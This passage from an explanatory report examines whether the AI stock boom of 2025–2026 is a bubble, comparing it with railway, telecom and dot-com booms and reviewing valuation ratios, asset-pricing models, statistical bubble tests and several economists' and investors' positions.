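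The market as a whole looks cheaper than it did in 2000, and it has become cheaper over the past year. On 29 October 2025 the S&P 500 traded at 23.1 times the next year's expected profits, according to Butters, an analyst at the data company FactSet. By late February 2026 the ratio was 21.6, compared with a ten-year average of 18.8, FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) reports. In May the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) still described share valuations as high, but around early November FactSet put the ratio at its lowest in more than three years.

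AI spending itself raises the forecasts used in this ratio of price to expected profit, because chipmakers book sales long before the buyers book most of the cost. Suppose a share costs $100 and the company expects a profit of $5 per share, which gives a ratio of 20. If $1 of that profit comes from a construction boom that will end, the share costs 25 times the lasting profit, which is as expensive as the market was in 2000.

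The market is also more concentrated than it was then. *The Capex Cycle* reports that the ten largest companies make up a record share of the S&P 500. If ten companies fell by 30% and the rest of the index didn't move, the index would lose 12% if they made up 40% of it, but 8% if they made up 27%. Some of the concentration reflects earnings, because the largest companies of 2026 earn a large share of all corporate profit, more than the technology leaders of 2000 did.

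### Differences that cut each way

The clearest difference from the telecom boom is that AI companies complain they cannot get enough chips, whereas WorldCom and its rivals built networks for customers who did not come. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes the fast memory that AI chips need as an increasingly binding constraint. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply most of that memory and about 70% of the world's ordinary computer memory.

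A shortage can end quickly, though, if existing equipment can do more, as happened with fibre. Engineers learned to send many colours of light through a single strand, so the capacity of existing cables grew much faster than companies laid new ones. AI developers likewise keep finding ways to serve more users with the same chips. Meta expects to make its agent Muse ten times as cost-efficient. If it did and use grew fivefold, the agent would need half as much computing power. If use grew twentyfold because the agent had become cheaper and better, it would need twice as much.

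The main buyers are also much richer than the telecom start-ups were, but that advantage is shrinking. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of the five largest American hyperscalers would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, and the results of four of them in that quarter supported this projection. In the wider economy, however, the Fed found in May that American business and household debt was still falling relative to GDP, according to Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026).

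Track and fibre held their value for later owners longer than AI chips can. Someone who bought a bankrupt fibre network in 2002 could leave most of it dark for ten years and still sell the capacity. Two-year-old chips bought in a slump have perhaps four useful years left, and they must compete with newer chips from the start. Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment would still be useful after a crash, but companies spend much less on them than on the computers inside.

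The short life of chips would make a crash worse for their owners but also shorter. If chips last six years and companies stopped buying them, about a sixth of the original capacity would disappear each year. A market with twice the chips it needed would then be back in balance after three years, even if demand never grew. Fibre lasts longer, so its glut ended only when traffic caught up. Suppliers like Nvidia could therefore expect orders to return sooner than Cisco's did.

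### Whether AGI has a counterpart

Investors in the earlier booms also heard great promises. In October 1845 the journalist Charles Mackay, better known for a book about the madness of crowds, wrote that railways would bring social and economic reforms "of the highest value and importance". He was one of a minority who expected Britain to need more than 100,000 miles of line. Internet promoters described a "new economy" in which old ways of valuing companies no longer applied.

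AGI's potential market is larger relative to the economy than the railways' was. British railways took in about £14 million in 1850, or between 2% and 3% of GDP. White-collar pay, the market that AGI would enter, is about a quarter of the world's output. AI also already does part of the work of building its successors, which railways could not do. If that feedback continued, revenue could grow in a way that forecasts based on passenger numbers or internet traffic would not have predicted.

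Railway shareholders also made a different kind of bet from investors in AGI. They hoped for dividends of perhaps 10% a year from measurable traffic, and they lost money because the traffic was too small. An investor who buys a lab's shares for a 3% chance of $50 trillion knows the bet will probably fail. Low revenue would hurt that investor too, but it would not prove that the price was wrong. The railway and telecom losses are therefore better evidence about data centres, which must earn back their cost from ordinary customers within a few years, than about the value of a small chance of AGI.

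The dot-com boom most closely resembles the bet on AGI. Investors in 2000 knew that most internet companies would fail and hoped that one or two would dominate a huge market. They were right about the market, and Amazon's later gains could have covered the losses on many failures. But an investor who bought every listed internet share in March 2000 would have missed two of the biggest winners, Google, which listed in 2004, and Facebook, which was founded that year. Similarly, an investor who now owns shares in every leading AI lab could be right that AGI is coming and still not own the company that builds it.

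## Can a bubble be told from a justified boom?

The heavy losses of investors in railways, telecoms and internet shares do not prove that they overpaid. A bubble is a price above what expected cash flows justify, which buyers pay because they hope to resell for more. A fair price can collapse too. In the earlier worked example, someone who paid exactly what the lab was worth would lose three-quarters of the money 97% of the time. An outsider who saw only the loss could not tell whether the chance of success had been 3%, as the buyer believed, or zero.

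A bubble can also end quietly if profits grow enough to justify the price. Wang and Chen cite 2019 research by Greenwood and colleagues, which found that a steep rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lead to low returns on average. An investor who sold after every steep rise would have avoided some crashes but missed some large gains.

### The joint-test problem

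The economist Eugene Fama pointed out that nobody can test whether investors price shares correctly without a model of the return they should require. If prices and the model disagree, either the prices or the model could be wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

Suppose a share costs $100 and will pay a dividend of $2 next year, and everyone agrees that its dividends will grow by 5% a year. An investor who requires a return of 7% values it at $2 / (0.07 − 0.05), or $100. An analyst who thinks such a risky share should return 8% values it at $67 and calls the price 50% too high. They disagree only about how much investors should earn for taking the risk, and dividend records cannot show which of them is right.

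With AI companies, people also disagree about the cash flows. The revenue needed to justify Anthropic's offer price, for example, depends heavily on its eventual profit margin. Wang and Chen suggest estimating a company's value under several scenarios and tracking how far its price exceeds each estimate. They would treat a large and growing gap as a warning only if there were other signs of a bubble, such as weak sales or heavy share issuance. This makes it less likely that a justified boom will be mistaken for a bubble, but the size of the gap still depends on the scenarios chosen.

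### How uncertainty raises a price

Even an investor who has no idea how fast a company will grow can have good reason to pay a lot for it. Suppose a share will pay a $5 dividend next year and investors require a 10% return.

| What investors believe about dividend growth | Value of the share |
|---|---|
| Certainly 4% a year | $83 |
| Certainly 1% a year | $56 |
| Certainly 7% a year | $167 |
| Equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year | $111 |

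Expected growth is 4% in both the first row and the last, but uncertainty adds a third to the price. Fast growth compounds, so it adds more value than slow growth takes away. When investors find out which rate is correct, the share price will rise or fall by 50%. If they learn instead that growth will be 4%, it will fall by 25%, even though their average forecast has not changed.

Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this to AI shares and predicts that their price-to-profit ratio will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. The prices themselves need not fall, because profits may grow faster than the ratio shrinks.

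### When a new technology's risk becomes everyone's risk

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which shares in a new technology can soar and then crash even though every investor is rational. A few small companies try the technology while the rest of the economy keeps using the old one. Nobody knows how much more productive the new technology will be, and investors learn by watching the small companies' profits.

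At first, a failure would hurt only the small companies. Investors can spread that risk across many shares, so they do not demand a higher return for it. Uncertainty therefore raises the price, as in the example above. In the model, it multiplies a young company's price by e^(½A²s²), where s is the uncertainty about the technology's yearly productivity gain and A is roughly the number of years over which the gain builds up. In the paper's main case, s is 4 percentage points and A starts at about 26, so uncertainty raises the price by about 73%. If s were 8 points, uncertainty would multiply the price by nine.

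When profits beat expectations, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt the technology. Investors cannot diversify away the risk this creates, because if everyone switches and the technology disappoints, everyone becomes poorer at once. They therefore require a higher return and will pay less for the same future profits. Early on, the good news about profits outweighs this effect and prices rise, but close to adoption the effect can be strong enough that prices fall while profits are still improving.

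After adoption, the multiplier becomes e^(½A²s²(1 − 2γ)), where γ measures risk aversion and is 4 in the main case. By the decision date, A is about 18 and learning has reduced s to about 3.5 percentage points. With these values, the small companies' shares are worth about 80% less after a narrow decision to adopt than after a narrow decision against it, although investors' beliefs about the technology are almost identical in the two cases.

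Investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model never expect the bust that follows a boom. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, and the economy adopted the technology in only about 2% of them. Historians see a boom followed by a bust because they study the technologies that succeeded, but investors at the time could not know that their technology would succeed. Across all the histories, investors earned a fair return on average.

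Pástor and Veronesi found some evidence that internet risk was spreading through the economy in the dot-com years. The Nasdaq's sensitivity to the wider market, which should rise as such risk spreads, doubled between 1997 and 2002.

### Why the model may not produce a crash

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) argues that the crash depends on the unrealistic assumption that the economy must decide on a single preset date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected decision from never adopting to adopting now, so all the added risk arrives at once. If companies can adopt whenever they like, the risk builds gradually and share prices rise throughout.

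Pástor and Veronesi had also solved this more flexible version and reported similar results, but they showed only the ratio of price to book value, the value of a company's assets in its accounts. Gutierrez and Ready reran the original code and found that the ratio falls because book value grows faster than the share price, which keeps rising. None of the 16 combinations of assumptions they tried produced a crash when companies adopted the new technology at around the typical date, though more extreme assumptions can still produce one.

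The dot-com crash also lacks the pattern the model requires, because internet companies' profitability fell along with their share prices. Rising risk therefore cannot be the main explanation for the crash.

Gutierrez and Ready tracked shares held by five AI funds from October 2022 to December 2025. Prices and profitability rose together, even though one survey found that about 70% of companies were already using AI. If widespread adoption lowered prices as the model describes, the effect should probably have begun to show. Alphabet's shares fell in October 2026, just after its cloud revenue had doubled. That looks a little like the effect, but weak growth in Search is a simpler explanation.

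The earlier example still holds despite this criticism. Uncertainty about growth can justify a high price, and bad news can then bring the price down. But the criticism weakens the claim that AI shares would crash because AI succeeded.

### The ECB economists' warning

In *The AI boom*, published on the European Central Bank's blog on 17 August 2026, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) argued that share prices are likely to fall whether or not today's prices are rational. The five economists wrote in their own names, not for the bank.

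Andersson and colleagues combined existing theory with data on valuations and shareholdings. They argued that if investors are rational, the risk of AI will spread through the economy as Pástor and Veronesi described, and investors will demand higher returns, which would push prices down. If investors are overconfident, prices will fall when the confidence fades, perhaps more sharply than in the rational case. Andersson and colleagues gave no probability or date for a fall, and they accepted that strong profit growth could prevent one if investors are rational.

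The rational half of this argument is weaker than it looks. Even in the original model, investors should expect a fall only if they already know that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Andersson and colleagues cite that model but not Gutierrez and Ready's reply, which appeared five months before their paper. They also rely on the examples of railways, electricity, radio and the internet, which people remember partly because shares in those industries boomed and crashed.

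Their main measure of valuation compares share prices with average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. For American shares, it is close to its historical peak, but FactSet's ratio of price to next year's expected profit has fallen over the past year. Rapid profit growth can explain much of the difference. If a company earned $1 a share for eight years, then $6 and then $10, a price of $240 would be 100 times its average profit but only 24 times its latest profit. The ten-year measure is the better guide only if today's profits are temporary.

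The data on who would lose money are more solid. In the third quarter of 2025, euro area households held about €440 billion in American technology shares, mostly through funds. A 30% fall would cost them about €132 billion. Andersson and colleagues added that governments and central banks have less room to soften the effects than they had after the dot-com crash.

*ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the ECB warned about the surge in listings in November and added that such surges can pass risk to inexperienced investors.

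### Tests for explosive prices

Some economists look for bubbles in price movements, which seems to avoid the need to estimate what a company is worth. Suppose $20 of a share's price is a bubble, buyers require a return of 10% a year, and the bubble has a 20% chance of bursting each year. To compensate buyers for that risk, the bubble must grow by 37.5% in every year it survives (1.10 / 0.80 = 1.375). If it survived for five years, it would reach $98. A growing bubble should therefore make the share price rise at an increasing rate.

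The econometricians Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed the best-known test for such acceleration. In simplified form, it estimates δ in this equation:

Price this month = δ × price last month + random shock

If δ is 1, the price wanders with no tendency to accelerate. If δ is 1.02, a $100 share tends to rise by $2 a month and a $200 share by $4. Researchers repeat the estimate over many periods with different start and end dates, then compare the strongest sign of acceleration with what simulated random prices produce. At the usual 5% level, the test should give a false alarm 5% of the time.

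The bubble test gives far more false alarms when a new technology raises profits. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated share prices that contained no bubble, with a new technology that raised dividend growth for some years before the effect faded. The test wrongly reported a bubble in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices with the long-run trend removed, and in 100% when applied to the ratio of price to dividends. In the simulations, investors correctly anticipated faster growth, and prices accelerated as it approached.

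When Chen and colleagues removed the technology's exact effect, false alarms returned to the normal rate. They knew that effect only because they had created the data themselves. Anyone doing the same with real shares has to estimate how much of the price the technology justifies, which brings back the joint-test problem.

An earlier version of the test can also mistake a turbulent period for a bubble, because it assumes that prices are equally volatile throughout. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, applied that version to 12 large technology and chip companies and found bubbles in 11 of them between 2022 and 2026. Their own version, which allows for changing volatility, found bubbles in six.

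### What the tests find in AI shares

The main studies disagree even about the same index.

| Study | Nasdaq index | Individual companies |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Bubble from December 2022 to January 2025 | Bubbles in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, but not Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells | No bubble, 2020–2026 | Bubbles in Alphabet, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Palantir and TSMC |
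| Chen and colleagues | No bubble left after allowing for technology, 2020–2025 | Possible bubbles in Apple and Tesla |

*Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025), which two of the test's inventors co-wrote, cleared only Apple among the seven companies, yet Apple is one of the two that Chen and colleagues still suspect. A second calculation in the paper supported only the weaker conclusion that all the shares were "near explosive".

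Sarkar and Wells dated bubbles in TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, from September 2025, and in Alphabet and Micron from October 2025. All three bubbles were continuing when the data ended in 2026. The test used a threshold that a share without a bubble would exceed about 10% of the time, so one false alarm among 12 companies would be unsurprising. When Sarkar and Wells estimated a range for δ, only Micron's lay entirely above 1. The test can also miss real bubbles. In one set of simulations, it found 64% to 98% of them.

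A detected bubble may mean little to a shareholder. Sarkar and Wells dated Nvidia's bubble from November 2023, after surprisingly good profits, to September 2024, but the shares were near a high of $147 two months after its supposed collapse. The test had detected only that the price had stopped accelerating, which can happen without investors losing money.

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of technology and speculation on the Nasdaq. They estimated how the index moved with productivity, patents and spending on information technology between 2006 and 2019, and used that relationship to predict the index for 2020 to 2025. The actual index was on average about 17% below the prediction, and the gap did not grow explosively. Most alternative versions of the model gave similar results, although one with nine variables showed a weak sign of a bubble.

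The prediction treats technology spending as evidence of real value, but a bubble can cause that spending. Chen and colleagues estimate that 10% more technology investment justifies an index about 23% higher. If excitement about AI led companies to buy servers they did not need, those purchases would make share prices look more reasonable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have ruled out speculation. The same method did find a bubble in the Nasdaq from December 1999 to March 2000, but only narrowly, and the finding disappeared under some reasonable changes to the method.

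### A verdict for each layer of the industry

Wang and Chen think investors should ask separately whether each part of the industry is in a bubble. They propose combining tests for explosive price growth with valuations, measures of hype and estimates of whether data centres will pay for themselves, but they did not run the tests. Their May 2026 verdicts are judgements based on published figures, such as Nvidia's revenue, and on surveys in which companies reported using AI widely but struggling to turn trials into profit.

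| Layer | What supports prices | Main danger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, high margins, scarcity | Customers order too much during a shortage | Well supported, but could still be too expensive |
| Cloud platforms | Existing customers and strong finances | Defensive spending that earns little | Largely supported |
| Data centres and power | Scarce electricity and sites | Long loans for equipment that ages quickly | Speculative projects look like a bubble |
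| Frontier labs | Fast-growing use | High computing costs and cheaper rivals | Highly valued private labs look like a bubble |
| Applications | Useful specialised products | Customers can switch easily | Companies with thin profits look like a bubble |
| AI agents | Could automate whole jobs | Unreliable work and legal liability | No separate verdict |

Sarkar and Wells found bubbles mostly among chip companies, the layer that Wang and Chen consider best supported. Both could be describing the same facts, because chipmakers' profits accelerated along with their share prices. The companies that worried Wang and Chen most were largely private and had no daily share price to test. Anthropic has had one only since 19 November, which is too short a record for a useful test.

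### Who thinks AI is a bubble, and why

People who disagree about a bubble often rely on different evidence, and some of them could be right at the same time.

| Who | Position | Evidence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Burry, investor | Companies overstate their AI profits | Chips become outdated quickly | Old chips still earning good rents after the shortage |
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | AI will raise output much less than its backers expect | Measured savings on existing tasks | Large productivity gains across the economy |
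| Basil Halperin, economist | A boom like the dot-com years, but faster | Real interest rates | Much faster growth, or a boom that fades |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, investor | AI companies will earn far more than most investors expect | Lab revenue and the pace of AI progress | Lab revenue far below $1 trillion at the end of 2027 |
| Andersson and colleagues, ECB economists | Prices will probably fall, bubble or not | Earlier technology booms | AI spreading widely while prices hold up |
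| Wang and Chen, researchers | A real revolution with bubbles in some layers | Revenue, surveys and history | Profits arriving in the layers they doubt |

Burry and Aschenbrenner disagree most directly, because AI companies would find it much harder to profit from higher revenue if chips lost their value in three years. Acemoglu's position is compatible with high share prices if a few companies keep most of a small gain. Halperin's position allows for a crash as well as a boom.

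Sceptics also have to judge when a fall will come. In November 2025, *Has the AI bubble burst?* (Sy, 2025) listed Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Capital Group among the firms whose warnings had made investors nervous. Bloomberg's *AI ‘Fatigue’ Leaves Investors Focused on S&P’s Other 493 Stocks* (2026) reported that by January a growing number of investors were betting that the long rise in AI shares was about to end, and doubted that AI would soon transform the economy and company profits. But someone who bet in January against the AI shares that Aschenbrenner's fund held could have run out of money before those shares fell in July.

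Wang and Chen also argue that a bubble can pay for useful assets, as happened with the railways, even if the original investors lose money. That gives investors no reason to buy the shares, though it may reassure the public and is a reason for regulators to be cautious about intervening. Chen and colleagues warn that a government that mistakes a justified rise for a bubble could slow the spread of a valuable technology. Regulators can avoid much of that risk by limiting how much banks and funds borrow to invest in AI, which would reduce the damage from a crash without requiring anyone to decide what the shares are worth.
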